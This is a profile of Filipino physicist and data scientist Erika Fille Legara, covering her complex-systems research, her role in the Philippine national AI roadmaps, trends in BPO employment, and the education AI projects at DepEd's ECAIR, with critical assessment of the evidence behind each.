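# Erika Fille Legara on AI policy, ethics and data science in the Philippines

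## Career and research in complex systems

Erika Fille Legara is a Filipino physicist and data scientist who heads the Education Center for AI Research (ECAIR), the artificial intelligence centre of the Philippine Department of Education (DepEd). She founded the country's first master's programme in data science and spent three and a half years as a director of a commercial bank. Her views are influential in Philippine AI policy because she helped write the national AI roadmap that the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) launched in 2021, runs a research centre that the roadmap proposed, and advises company boards on overseeing AI in a country with no AI law.

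### Career

Legara earned her bachelor's (2006), master's (2008) and doctorate (2011) in physics at the University of the Philippines, according to the Department of Science and Technology's profile *Erika Fille Tupas Legara*. She taught at the university's National Institute of Physics as an instructor and then an assistant professor. In 2010 she attended the summer school of the Santa Fe Institute, the American research centre that pioneered the study of complex systems. By June 2012 she was a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore at the Institute of High Performance Computing, part of the state research agency A*STAR. She rose through three grades of scientist there, and the Asian Institute of Management's faculty page *Erika Fille T. Legara, PhD* also lists a fellowship at the Singapore Immunology Network.

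In 2017 she joined the Asian Institute of Management (AIM), a business school in Metro Manila, where she led the new MSc in Data Science until 2024. She also served as deputy managing director of AIM's laboratory for analytics, computing and complex systems. The DTI launched the Center for AI Research (CAIR) in July 2024, and Legara became its first managing director. She kept the post when DepEd took over the centre in February 2025 and renamed it ECAIR.

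Published biographies disagree about Legara's current posts. DepEd (2026) identified her as ECAIR's managing director on 26 February, as did the author's note to her March 2026 BusinessWorld article, *What boards should demand from AI*. The note also calls her an associate professor at AIM and a co-founder of CorteX Innovations. Money20/20's *Dr Erika Fille Legara*, a conference biography from her time at CAIR, lists the professorship as a past post, but AIM still listed her as faculty on work leave in August 2026.

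Her best-documented board seat was at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), where she became an independent director in July 2022. According to Manila Bulletin's *RCBC taps former Ayala CFO as independent director* (2026), the bank moved her to its advisory board in January 2026 so that she could work more closely with its staff on AI and data analytics. She gave up seats on the committees for risk oversight, audit and compliance, corporate governance, and related party transactions, which Context.ph's *RCBC reloads board with finance firepower* (2026) counted among the bank's most powerful. As an adviser, she no longer shares a director's responsibility for the bank's decisions. Her March 2026 note still lists her as serving on "corporate boards" but names no company. Until the move, she was running a government AI centre while overseeing a bank's risks, which gave her first-hand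 knowledge of both sides of AI governance and an interest in each.

Legara is a fellow of the Institute of Corporate Directors and a certified AI governance professional. In 2023 she became the first Filipino to earn a cyber risk governance certificate from the DCRO Institute, which trains board members. Her main scientific honour in the Philippines is the National Academy of Science and Technology's Outstanding Young Scientist award, which she received in 2020. She also received Junior Chamber International's Outstanding Young Men award in 2018, and Asian Scientist magazine included her in its list of 100 leading researchers in 2023.

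### Complex systems and the 2012 essay

While Legara was a doctoral student, family and friends used to ask her why a physicist was studying multilevel marketing, government procurement and newspaper coverage of contraception. She answered in a two-part essay for The Philippine Star. Legara (2012) wrote in *Complexity & the Philippine Society* that a complex system consists of many entities whose interactions produce an emergent collective behaviour, so that the whole shows order without a central controller. Flocks of birds behave this way, as do the cells of the immune system, which signal to one another and converge on an invader.

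Legara's last example was society, which she wrote was the reason she had entered the field. She studied it as a network, a mathematical abstraction in which people are nodes and their relationships are links. A virus that reaches someone with two hundred contacts will usually spread faster than one that reaches someone with few, so a health ministry with a limited supply of vaccines has reason to consider who connects to whom as well as how many people are ill. Legara asked what the most effective and cheapest way to slow an epidemic would be, and extended the idea to traffic jams, financial crashes, poverty and corruption, all of which, she argued, depend on how people interact.

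She therefore argued that physicists and mathematicians should work with sociologists and anthropologists, narrowing the gap between the "hard" and "soft" sciences, so that the Philippines could have "more grounded and well thought out policies". The case for modelling is stronger for epidemics and traffic, which have mechanisms that a modeller can write down and check against counts. The essay offers no such mechanism for poverty and corruption. Her premise that interaction influences them is true of nearly everything in social life, and does not show that a network model would serve a policymaker better than an economist's survey. Her call for collaboration partly addresses this difficulty, since someone has to know which relationships are worth modelling.

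Legara's other main tool is the agent-based model, which the essay does not cover. A network records who or what connects to what, while an agent-based model adds behaviour over time. The programmer creates many simulated individuals, gives each a few rules, lets them interact, and watches what pattern results. A planner can then change a rule or add more individuals and run the model again. The obvious weakness is that wrong rules produce a wrong pattern just as readily, so it is important to check the output against something the modeller did not put in.

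### Simulating Singapore's trains

Her work on Singapore's rail network is an example of such a check. Legara did the study with Nasri Bin Othman, Vicknesh Selvam and Christopher Monterola, who had co-supervised her doctorate. All four were then at the Institute of High Performance Computing. *Simulating Congestion Dynamics of Train Rapid Transit using Smart Card Data* (Othman, Legara and colleagues, 2014) examines how many more passengers the trains could take before service broke down.

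Singapore's Land Transport Authority supplied the team with anonymised fare-card records of more than 14 million train journeys, made with 2 million different cards over one week. Passengers tap these cards on entering and leaving a station, and each record gave the stations of entry and exit, the time of entry and the duration of the trip. The team fed the stations and entry times into the simulation and held back the actual durations to compare with the travel times the model produced.

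A fare card does not record the route, and between many pairs of stations there is more than one. The team inferred the choice from the travel times. If some passengers take a quick route and others a slow one, the distribution of times for that pair of stations will tend to show two humps. Othman and colleagues first listed the plausible routes, leaving out those with too many changes or too long a detour. They then fitted the observed distribution p(t) as a weighted sum of curves,

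p(t) = w₁g₁(t) + w₂g₂(t) + …,

in which each g is a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the side of late arrivals, and the weights w add up to 1. They matched each curve to a route by its average duration and the distance covered. The weight of the curve then served as the probability that a passenger takes that route. If w₁ is 0.7, seven in ten simulated passengers go the first way.

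The simulated network had 121 stations and seven lines. Trains left every 1.5 to 4.5 minutes at peak hours, and a full-size train could hold 1,920 people. For every journey in the fare data, the program created one commuter, who appeared at the recorded station and time, walked to the platform, waited, boarded if there was room, changed trains if necessary and walked out at the destination. A commuter who found the train full had "missed" it and waited for the next one.

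To test the model, the team compared simulated and real travel times using several measures, including the Bhattacharyya coefficient, BC = ∫√(p(t)q(t)) dt, where p is the real distribution and q the simulated one. It equals 1 when the two are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. The average over 30 runs was 0.936, a close match. Two stricter measures gave values near 0.8, and the team attributed the difference to their sensitivity to noise. The team tested only pairs of stations with at least 2,000 trips in a day, which was 52 to 121 pairs, depending on the day, out of more than 14,000 possible pairs. The result is good evidence that the model works on the busiest connections but provides little evidence about the quiet ones.

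One mismatch appeared at certain stations next to the end of a line, where the distribution of real travel times had a second peak that the simulation lacked. Earlier research had suggested that some passengers there first ride out to the terminus to get a seat for the long trip into town. The simulated commuters were not programmed to do this, and the model's trains were running normally, so the team concluded that the extra time came from passengers' behaviour rather than from crowding.

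Othman and colleagues then increased the number of daily journeys in steps of 100,000, from 2,078,010, the total for one Monday, to about 6 million. A person who travels to work and back counts twice in these totals, so the paper's "population" of 2 million is a number of journeys, not people. With about 10% more journeys, travel times hardly changed, but missed trains nearly tripled, from 22,000 to 62,000. Beyond that point, both rose exponentially. Closing the gates of overcrowded stations to new arrivals reduced delays for everyone else but did not remove the threshold, and at 6 million journeys it shut out more than 652,000 people.

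The team also simulated shifting 5% to 30% of peak-hour passengers to earlier trips in the morning or later ones in the evening. Shifting 20% worked best, but even then the improvement was modest. The network was already close to its limit, so off-peak incentives alone would not be enough if ridership kept growing. The team suggested more frequent trains and new lines instead.

The study supports the existence of a tipping point better than any exact location for it, which limits how far a minister could rely on the 10% figure. Each step in the simulation added almost 5% to the base, so the threshold rests on the second or third step of a coarse scale. The team placed it only somewhere between 2 and 3 million journeys, at a different point for each measure. They also had to estimate the train timetable from public information, and warned that their counts of crowding and missed trains were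 highly sensitive to it and needed further calibration. That warning applies to the tripling of missed trains. The extra passengers were copies of existing ones, and the model did not account for people switching to buses or for new housing adding passengers at quiet stations.

In *Inferring Passenger Type from Commuter Eigentravel Matrices*, Legara and Monterola (2015) trained a classifier on three months of fare card records to tell adults, students and senior citizens apart by their travel routines. It was right 76% of the time, against a chance-derived threshold of 41%. They recommended the method to transport planners and to market researchers, who could use it to target advertisements. A regulator might instead see this accuracy as a sign that travel records can reveal a person's age group even without a name.

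### Studies of Philippine problems

Legara's research on the Philippines includes joint work on school hazards and student learning (2018) and on forecasting the water level at Angat Dam with neural networks (2022). Three other lines of work are closer to what she had called for in the essay, because they treat Philippine society itself as a complex system.

The earliest study is about multilevel marketing, in which members earn money from the sales of people they recruit. Regulators distrust these businesses because they resemble pyramid schemes. In *Earning potential in multilevel marketing enterprises*, Legara, Monterola and colleagues (2008) compared two recruitment structures: the binary, in which each member has at most two people directly below them, and the unilevel, which has no such limit. In both, growth slowed once the network passed a certain size, contrary to what recruiters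 promise. Earnings in the binary structure followed the "80–20" rule, with about a fifth of the members earning about four-fifths of the money, and the newest members did worst. In the unilevel structure, earnings did not depend on a member's position. These results agreed well with field data from Philippine companies. A regulator could conclude that the payout structure itself deserves scrutiny. Whether a given company is a fraud is a separate question that depends on factors such as whether anyone outside the network buys the product.

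Legara studied news coverage of a decades-long dispute over population policy and contraception. In media research, a frame is the central idea a report uses to make sense of an issue and suggest what is at stake. In *News Framing of Population and Family Planning Issues via Syntactic Network Analysis*, Legara, Monterola and colleagues (2010) sampled 146 articles published in the newspaper Manila Bulletin between 1988 and 2007. They turned the text into a network of concepts, linking those that occurred together, and found three clusters: one about economic development, one about the health of mothers, and one aligned with the Catholic Church. A later study, with the communication scholar Clarissa David as lead author, examined the terms used for the issue. "Population control" was associated with economic goals, "reproductive health" with the health of women and young people, and "responsible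 parenthood" with the Church.

The practical lesson for someone drafting a bill is that its name may determine what the public thinks the debate is about. Legara and her co-authors went further in 2010 and claimed that the country had failed to agree on a population policy because the two sides argued within mismatched frames. The evidence for that claim is weaker, because the sample is about seven articles a year from a single newspaper, and a map of what reporters wrote cannot show what influenced legislators, who may have understood each other perfectly well and disagreed. The three clusters are better supported, since David, Legara and others also found three frames in a 2011 paper comparing two methods of human coding.

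Legara worked with David again on a study of elections. Filipinos choose twelve senators at a time from a national list, and weak parties give them little guidance. In *How Voters Combine Candidates on the Ballot*, Legara and David (2015) applied cluster analysis to exit polls from the 2010 election to see which candidates voters tended to choose together. Voters often combined media celebrities with members of national political dynasties. The voters most likely to choose these candidates had little schooling and low incomes, lived in rural areas and often abstained. Legara and David explained the pattern by name recall, meaning that voters who know little about the candidates pick the names that come to mind. This explanation would support giving rural voters better information about the rest of the list. But an exit poll records choices and not the reasons for them, and a poor farmer may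 back a powerful family for reasons that no voter guide would change, such as the hope of a road or a job.

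## The national AI roadmaps and their plans for jobs

Legara began working on national AI policy in December 2019, when she and Christopher Monterola, her longtime co-author and by then a colleague at AIM, signed an agreement with DTI to draft a strategy. BusinessMirror reported that the two presented a framework that was to be "data-driven and consultative". They would analyse AI's effects on the country's industries and workforce, then recommend policies such as training programmes and AI laboratories. A task force of academics, officials and business people would support them. Legara wrote in *AI Roadmap for the Philippines*, a short note on her website, that she and Monterola would also help to set up the task force.

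DTI launched the National AI Roadmap online on 5 May 2021. In a speech that DTI published, Trade Secretary Ramon Lopez credited the two scientists with doing research and analyses for the roadmap and helping the department put it together. They presented it at the launch in a 20-minute slot, according to DTI's programme, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Roadmap* (2021). Nine other government bodies took part in the initiative, according to a DTI newsletter (2021). The roadmap is therefore a government policy that Legara helped to write, so its claims are not necessarily her own opinions.

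For the consultation, the drafters held focus groups with more than 30 executives and company founders from the country's three main island groups. The text that DTI published shows less evidence of the promised analysis. The roadmap's figures on jobs and growth come from consultancies such as McKinsey and Kearney and from earlier academic work. Legara and Monterola had earlier reconstructed a week of Singapore's train journeys from fare-card data, but the roadmap has no comparable model of the Philippine labour market.

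### The 2021 plan

The drafters used "AI" to mean narrow systems that learn a specific task from data, such as filtering spam or predicting when a machine will break down. They divided the plan into four dimensions, seven "strategic imperatives" and 42 tasks, and assigned each task to one or more government agencies.

Digitisation and infrastructure accounts for 12 tasks, most of them about internet access and data. In October 2020 the average fixed broadband speed in the Philippines was 27 megabits per second, compared with 88 worldwide. The drafters wanted economic zones, government offices and universities to reach the global average and every household to have at least 1 megabit per second. They also proposed a national data centre and a "research cloud" that would rent cheap computing power to academics and small firms. They reasoned that large companies already hold more customer data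 than small ones can collect, and that AI would widen the gap.

Research and development has 15 tasks, from grants for work on algorithms to tax breaks for startups. Workforce development has 12, including data literacy in secondary schools, teacher training and retraining for adults. Regulation has only three, one of which is to form a committee of ethicists, human rights lawyers, academics and industry experts to guard against the misuse of data and algorithms.

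The drafters identified five barriers that kept companies from adopting AI. Many managers did not understand the technology, knew of few Philippine examples, and would not pay for something whose value they could not see. Small firms lacked computing equipment, and firms of every size lacked skilled staff. Some large companies could afford the technology but bought it without a plan connecting it to their business. Apart from the Data Privacy Act of 2012, the country had little law on which uses of AI were acceptable.

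The drafters proposed a National Center for AI Research as their main answer to several of these problems. AI research needs data and computing power, which most universities and small firms cannot afford on their own. A shared centre could run the data centre and the research cloud, employ full-time scientists, help small businesses use their own data and give multinational companies a research partner. The drafters advised starting with hackathons and short projects before building the centre. Their list of foreign models began with Singapore's A*STAR, the agency where Legara and Monterola had both worked.

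The Philippines was spending less than 0.2% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on research and development. The drafters proposed an extra 38.5 billion pesos (about $800 million) a year, which would have doubled the rate to 0.4%, still well short of their 1% benchmark. They wrote that the money would "immediately bear fruit" in more competitive industries, but they did not estimate how much of it a centre like A*STAR would need.

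Some of the advice concerned the drafters' own employer, AIM. Task 17 is to encourage universities to place students in companies' research projects, and its example is AIM's MSc in Data Science, which Legara led. AIM was an obvious example, since few Philippine schools taught the subject. The programme's students had worked on 25 projects in two years, and its "stakeholders" put the potential business impact at $10 million in 2019 and $40 million in 2020. The drafters suggested that the government support and promote the scheme. But the estimates came from people with a stake in the projects, and a minister deciding whether to pay for more of them would want to know how much the companies had actually saved.

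### From a jobs forecast to a responsible agency

Task 39 of the roadmap assigns an agency to address jobs that machines may take over. The roadmap cited a 2017 McKinsey estimate that machines could do 48% of the work of Philippine employees, the equivalent of 18.2 million jobs, including 6 million in agriculture, 3.4 million in retail and 2.4 million in manufacturing. It also cited a 2019 study that put the automation risk for workers aged 15 to 24 at 76%. These figures describe what is technically possible, and the roadmap noted that AI could replace little work in places that did not yet have basic machinery or sensors.

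They responded by assigning three agencies to find out which jobs were vulnerable, which skills those workers would need to upgrade and which skills employers would want in future. The agencies were DTI, the National Economic and Development Authority (NEDA), then the government's planning agency, and TESDA, which runs vocational training. The labour department was not included, although it shares responsibility for other retraining tasks.

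The training would have three levels. Most workers would learn what AI is and how to explore data with ordinary business software, some would learn to apply simple models in their own field, and a few would take graduate degrees. Employers would get incentives to offer courses, and a voluntary industry levy could help pay for them.

Task 39 has no deadline, no budget and no target for the number of workers to retrain, so the agencies could have completed it by publishing a list. Elsewhere the drafters set measurable goals, such as reaching the top 30 of the Global Innovation Index within five years and attracting at least five major companies by 2023. They also wanted the government to count the jobs that AI displaced or created, but only those resulting from university-industry partnerships.

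None of the 42 tasks deals specifically with business process outsourcing (BPO), the call centres and back offices that serve foreign companies. The drafters noted that lawmakers feared job losses in the industry. They were more hopeful, and expected new degrees such as AIM's to help the country move from BPO to processing and analysing data. To support this, they cited a forecast of 10 million new data science jobs between 2018 and 2023, without saying where these would be. The roadmap's own employment figures imply a Philippine workforce of about 42 million, so the forecast is plausible only for a much larger region or the world.

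At the launch, Lopez went further, telling his audience to see the fear of mass unemployment as "an opportunity for new possibilities" and predicting that AI would "create more wealth than it destroys". Even if he was right about wealth, a call-centre agent who loses her job may not be the person a company hires as a data analyst. The roadmap Legara helped draft is also optimistic, though more cautious than Lopez, but she does not appear to have made any public statement about BPO jobs in her own name.

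### Roadmap 2.0 and the launch of CAIR

On 3 July 2024, DTI launched a revised strategy, Roadmap 2.0, with support from the Asian Development Bank. DTI (2024) said the main additions were generative AI (which produces text, images and other content) and more attention to ethics and governance. OECD's *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, describes the new structure.

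| | 2021 roadmap | Roadmap 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic imperatives | 7 | 7, on the same subjects |
| Tasks | 42 | 30 |
| Fourth dimension | Regulation | AI governance and ethics |
| Generative AI | Absent | Included |
| Proposed research spending | 0.4% of GDP as a first step | 1% of GDP |
| National research centre | Proposed | Launched as CAIR |

The seven imperatives are to build reliable networks, improve access to data, educate future AI specialists, retrain the workforce, develop an ethical AI "ecosystem", advance AI research and use AI to speed up innovation. All seven were in the 2021 roadmap. Roadmap 2.0 repeats the proposal for a committee of ethics experts, which suggests the government had not formed one in the three years between the two roadmaps.

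Generative AI mattered more to the jobs plan than the similar structure suggests. In 2021 the drafters assumed that AI was best at routine work, and they advised people to develop creative and emotional skills that machines lacked. That advice is less reassuring now that AI can write and hold conversations, particularly for customer service workers.

The evidence does not show that Legara wrote or edited Roadmap 2.0. DTI's announcement identifies her as CAIR's Chief AI and Data Officer but does not mention her as an author. The OECD entry lists DTI and its Competitiveness and Innovation Group as the responsible organisations and names no individuals. It dates the consultations from 2019, so it includes the process that she and Monterola began. Her influence on the revision is clearest in the structure that DTI kept from the first roadmap.

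She did have a leading role in CAIR, which DTI launched on the same day. The centre had a team of six specialists, with Sebastian Ibañez as her deputy, and planned to start with healthcare and then move into agriculture. Its budget was 70 million pesos for two years, according to the Philippine News Agency (2024). That is 35 million a year, less than a thousandth of the annual increase in national research spending that the 2021 roadmap called for.

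Alfredo Pascual, who had succeeded Lopez as trade secretary, wanted CAIR to earn money from research contracts before the end of 2024 and eventually to pay for itself. He planned two projects for the government and two for companies in the remaining months of the year. Contract income would have reduced the centre's dependence on the budget, but relying on it conflicted with the original case for a shared centre, because the small firms that most needed help with AI were the least able to pay for it.

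### BPO employment since the roadmaps

By 2025, economists saw different Philippine jobs as most at risk than the 2021 drafters had. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (2025), an International Monetary Fund study, used labour force survey data to estimate how far AI could perform the tasks in each occupation and whether it was more likely to help workers or replace them. About a third of workers were highly exposed to AI. AI was likely to complement the work of some 60% of that group, leaving roughly 13% of the workforce more vulnerable. The most exposed workers were young, urban, female, well paid and college-educated, and BPO had the highest share of jobs at risk. In its 2017 estimate, McKinsey had emphasised farm work and other physical labour.

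The hoped-for move from call centres, where jobs were most exposed, to data analysis had also made little progress. AMRO, a regional economic research organisation, found that contact centres still accounted for 89% of the industry's employment and 83% of its revenue in 2024. These shares imply that the average worker in the rest of the industry brought in about two-thirds more revenue than a contact-centre worker, so the drafters were right that higher-value services would be worth having.

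Even so, employment kept growing. The industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a November column by J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, cited figures from the contact centres' trade association showing that full-time staff rose 4%, or around 60,000, to 1.68 million. A trade association has an interest in good news, but Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also described rising employment in overseas call centres.

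Rogelberg quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI was fuelling the industry's expansion. The industry may instead be growing because companies need fewer agents overall but are moving more of the remaining work to cheaper countries. If so, the Philippines could gain jobs for several years while AI reduces the total number of agents, then start losing them once there is little work left to move.

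There are already signs of strain. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, found that job growth in Philippine BPO was slowing while export revenue continued to rise, as one would expect if each worker were handling more business. Punongbayan considered entry-level opportunities the main challenge. A fall in hiring would hurt new graduates first and could go unnoticed in total employment for some time, because companies can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) likewise reported that automation was starting to replace tasks that outsourcing workers had handled. There was no mass unemployment in BPO by late 2026, but two more years of growth would be better evidence against that prospect than the current headcount.

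The government has promised to retrain more than 300,000 BPO workers, according to People Matters, a human resources publication. That is about one in six of the industry's employees, and a far more concrete commitment than Task 39. Its value depends on the jobs and wages the workers get afterward, so the government would need to record those as well as count certificates.

### What the government carried out

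Setting up CAIR is the clearest example of a task that the government completed, although it took three years. In February 2025, seven months after its launch, the centre moved from DTI to DepEd and turned to problems in schools. Its main focus was no longer the small manufacturers and farmers it was meant to serve under the 2021 roadmap.

Research spending rose more slowly than planned. When DTI set the 1% target in July 2024, it gave the national rate as 0.30% of GDP. BusinessWorld's *AI and Philippines' economic strategic directions* (December 2025) put public research spending below 0.4%, roughly the first step the 2021 drafters had proposed. The article called the roadmap "strong in vision but short in operational detail" and criticized it for not specifying how much to invest in training people. High electricity prices were another obstacle to the planned computing facilities.

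BusinessWorld also criticised the division of AI work among many departments. The slides in Ibañez's *Transforming the Philippine Education Landscape through AI and Data Science* (2025) list eight agencies for one of Roadmap 2.0's seven imperatives. Shared responsibility is hard to avoid when a strategy covers broadband, schools and factories, and the 2021 drafters had proposed an AI Council to oversee all of it. But NEDA's *Policy Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still listed fragmented governance as a barrier in February 2025, along with poor infrastructure and a lack of technical expertise.

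The Department of Science and Technology (DOST) meanwhile drew up the National AI Strategy for the Philippines. Its secretary, Renato Solidum, told Manila Bulletin (2025) that the strategy had five parts, to be phased in between 2024 and 2028: infrastructure, workforce, innovation, ethics and policy, and deployment. These overlap heavily with Roadmap 2.0. DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program* reported that DOST launched a National AI Center for Research and Innovation on 26 February 2026. The 2021 roadmap had made DOST one of five agencies responsible for building a single national centre, but the country now had two, this one and Legara's at DepEd.

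There is a case for having both, since a centre devoted to schools cannot also serve every industry. But they may compete for the same scarce scientists and money. Franz de Leon, who heads the DOST institute that runs the AI programme, said that earlier government projects had too often depended on temporary funding or particular teams. "The challenge was never ambition," he said. "It was continuity." CAIR began with a two-year budget and changed departments before the first year was over.

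## Data science teaching and AI in the school system

Legara spent seven years training data scientists before her AI centre moved to the department that runs the country's public schools. She founded AIM's MSc in Data Science, whose company projects the 2021 roadmap held up as an example. In 2022 Eduniversal, a French ratings agency, ranked the programme third for data analytics in the Far East, behind the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Waseda Business School in Tokyo. The ranking mixes full master's degrees with MBA electives such as Waseda's, so it is better evidence of AIM's standing among business schools than of what its graduates can do.

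### The 2023 talk on the AI education gap

Legara cited the ranking in *Bridging the AI Education Gap in Developing Countries*, a talk she gave at an Asian Development Bank event in September 2023. She described the gap as a shortage of the practitioners, trained educators, infrastructure and partnerships that a country needs to teach AI.

Practitioners can mentor students and bring real problems into the classroom, but developing countries have few local experts, and many potential teachers have never worked with AI in industry. Educators must keep their courses current and give students hands-on practice, but trainers are scarce and have little access to further training. Legara also saw too little teaching that combined data science and AI with other disciplines. She listed inadequate equipment, unreliable internet and a lack of modern laboratories as infrastructure problems. Partnerships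 with companies and foreign universities could bring in resources and make courses more relevant, but they are difficult to form. She also thought that academic and government plans were poorly aligned.

Legara proposed building up all four. They depend on one another, since a country with few practitioners has few people who can train its teachers, and good equipment is of little use without either. But she did not rank them or estimate their cost, so her proposal doesn't show where a minister with money for only one should start. AIM had an easier task than most schools because a business school in Manila's financial district can recruit practitioners and find companies with data to share. A public high school in a remote province may not have a working internet connection.

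### Why DepEd took over the centre

DepEd launched ECAIR on 20 February 2025. At the launch, Education Secretary Sonny Angara said of the centre under DTI that "it seems like it's no longer a priority under the current administration", and that he had offered to use it for education (Chi, 2025, *'This is the future'*). President Marcos had been in office throughout, so Angara probably meant DTI's new leadership. Alfredo Pascual, the trade secretary who wanted the centre to pay for itself, had stepped down four weeks after opening it. His successor, Cristina Roque, gave Angara ten high-powered laptops as a first step in sharing resources, according to Malaya's *DepEd to host PH Center for AI Research* (2025).

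Angara described an opportunity more than a plan, but the move made practical sense because DepEd keeps records on about 60,000 public and private schools and has staff who can act on the analysis. Legara thanked Angara for "adopting" it and said that it would concentrate on "real world applications": making better use of learning resources, improving student assessment and predicting the effects of education policy. She said AI "must transform how we teach, how we learn, how we make decisions".

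Roman Romulo, who chairs the basic education committee in the House of Representatives, accepted that AI was the future but told DepEd not to lose sight of "reading, reading, reading". The test results support him. *Research-backed EDCOM II report pushes reforms amid PH proficiency collapse*, a summary of a congressional commission's findings by the government research institute PIDS, puts the share of learners who meet proficiency standards at about 30.5% in Grade 3 and only 0.4% by Grade 12. Romulo also hoped that the scientists would improve DepEd's data collection, and much of ECAIR's early work was on records rather than lessons.

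In June 2025 Ibañez, Legara's deputy, listed seven projects. SABAY may identify some of the children who need help learning to read, but none of the projects teaches reading.

| Project | Input | Output | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGLA | Images of children; health and growth records | Learners who may be stunted or underweight | Schools |
| SABAY | A pupil's responses in short speech activities | Whether the pupil may need further assessment | Teachers |
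| PAARAL | School locations, roads, fees and subsidies | Gaps in access to private schools | DepEd's subsidy office |
| DUNONG | Results of the qualifying exam for principals | Exam reports and gaps in candidates' skills | DepEd's training academy |
| TALINO | Data on school facilities and needs | A map of the schools most in need | Staff who match schools with donors |
| SALIKSEEK | Staff questions; validated education data | Answers written by generative AI | Planning staff |
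| LIGTAS | Satellite, weather and school data | Flood, landslide and heat risks at each school | DepEd's disaster office |

### Screening children

At the launch, Legara said that the centre was using computer vision, in which software interprets images, to automatically detect stunting (being too short for one's age) and wasting (being too thin for one's height), so that schools could direct nutritional help to the children who need it. Stunting affects 23.6% of Filipino children in early childhood. The work became SIGLA, which received approval in the third quarter of 2025 for a pilot in ten Metro Manila schools, according to ECAIR's *AI Research for Philippine Education*.

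Manila Bulletin's *Inside DepEd's AI initiative* (2025) reported that DepEd credits SIGLA with cutting the time a teacher spends entering health data from nearly four hours a year to less than two. The saving came from cleaning up inconsistent records of children's health and body measurements, so it does not show that the software can recognise a malnourished child from an image. Neither that report nor Manila Bulletin's *AI in Philippine education* (2025), which covered ECAIR's midyear results, gave an accuracy rate for SIGLA.

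In *NutriScreener*, Khan, Vatsa and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a comparable Indian system on images of 2,141 children and reported a recall of 0.79, meaning that it found 79% of the malnourished children. If a tool with that recall screened 1,000 children, 236 of them stunted, it would miss about 50. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the tool replaces. Schools can already measure height with a tape and weight with a scale, the measurements that define stunting and wasting. An image tool could do a lot of good if it prompts a teacher to measure a child again, but if it replaces measuring, the malnourished children it misses could go without help.

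SABAY screens Grade 2 pupils for dyslexia and speech sound disorders. The pupil completes short speech activities, and the app helps the teacher decide whether the child needs a fuller assessment, but it does not diagnose. DepEd tested SABAY in ten schools across five regions and plans to introduce it nationwide in 2027, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd to expand AI tools for early screening, dropout prevention in 2027* (2026). A session takes about 14.5 minutes, compared with up to two hours for the Multi-Factored Assessment Tool, one of the tests teachers now use. Angara said SABAY would let schools catch difficulties "much earlier", Newsbytes.PH reported in *DepEd expands testing of AI screening tool for Grade 2 pupils* (2026).

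The shorter session is a measured gain, though the older test, judging by its name, covers more than speech. A teacher would still need nearly ten hours to screen a class of 40. Earlier detection is a prediction that depends on how many children with difficulties the app misses and how many children it flags unnecessarily. Both error rates could be affected by language, since Filipino children grow up speaking many languages and the software could mistake an unfamiliar accent for a disorder. Tests in five regions are a start, but a national rollout will reach children whose speech differs from anything the developers heard in ten schools.

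DepEd also plans to extend Talaan, which flags learners at risk of dropping out, to 300 schools. A false warning may waste an hour of a counsellor's time or lead a teacher to expect less of a child who was doing well, so schools need to decide in advance what they must do when they receive a warning.

### Vouchers and school places

Legara also promised "AI-driven voucher distribution". In the week of the launch, DepEd was investigating a dozen private schools suspected of claiming senior high school vouchers for "ghost students", and Angara was open to using AI to detect such fraud. ECAIR later presented PAARAL, a project that examined whether the subsidies were large enough and whether students could reach the schools. At a June 2025 forum organised by the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS) and the University of the Philippines, ECAIR's Sebastian Felipe Bundoc said that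 the average senior high school student had to pay ₱20,000 despite a ₱9,000 subsidy.

The centre's most detailed published results concern a separate programme, Educational Service Contracting, which pays part of the fees for students who enter private schools in Grade 7. DepEd wants it to relieve crowding in public schools. *Student Flow Modeling for School Decongestion via Stochastic Gravity Estimation* (Bundoc, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers Metro Manila and the two neighbouring regions. Legara is one of its four authors, and the method is similar to the one in her work on Singapore's trains. The team estimated people's choices from administrative records, then simulated what would happen when places ran out.

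They began with a gravity model, which takes its name from Newton's law. It predicts more students moving between two schools when the schools are large or attractive, and fewer when they are far apart. In simplified form, the expected number of subsidised students going from elementary school i to private school j is

F = A × d^(−0.45) × c^(−0.10),

where d is the distance by road, c is the fee left after the subsidy, and A combines the other factors, such as the income of each municipality. The team estimated the exponents from 29,224 observations. Doubling the distance reduces the expected number of students by about 27%, while doubling the cost reduces it by only about 7%.

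The simulation then limited these flows to the places available. It went through pairs of schools in random order and, for each pair, enrolled as many students as the smallest of three numbers: the predicted flow, the candidates still unplaced at the elementary school, and the subsidised slots still open at the private school. The results were averaged over 100 runs. There were 562,958 candidates for 106,654 slots. With ₱1,000 off the fee, the model placed 99,992 students, 34.7% more than the 74,232 who actually held subsidies. Raising the reduction to ₱20,000 added only 1,826 students.

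Bundoc and colleagues concluded that the number of slots, rather than the size of the subsidy, limits the programme, and recommended adding slots near crowded schools. Families' weak response to price supports the claim about subsidy size, but the claim about slots is harder to reconcile with the records, which show more than 32,000 slots empty. A discount of ₱1,000 is too small to fill most of them if families care so little about price. The projected increase must come mainly from the assumption that students who had never used the subsidy would behave like those who had. More than half of the extra relief for crowded schools came from routes that no subsidised student had yet taken. Families may have avoided those routes because nobody told them about the schools, which DepEd could fix cheaply, or for reasons the data do not capture, such as religion. A trial that informed families in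 some districts and not in others would help to show which explanation is right.

The model's errors were also large for individual schools. It was off by an average of 1.6 students per pair, compared with an average of about 2.5 students per pair (74,232 students across 29,224 pairs). These errors partly cancel out in regional totals, so the model is better suited to deciding where to add slots than to predicting a particular school's intake. Even if all the existing slots were used, they would take only about 6% of the students heading for crowded public schools. That estimate can help a department decide how many classrooms it still has to build.

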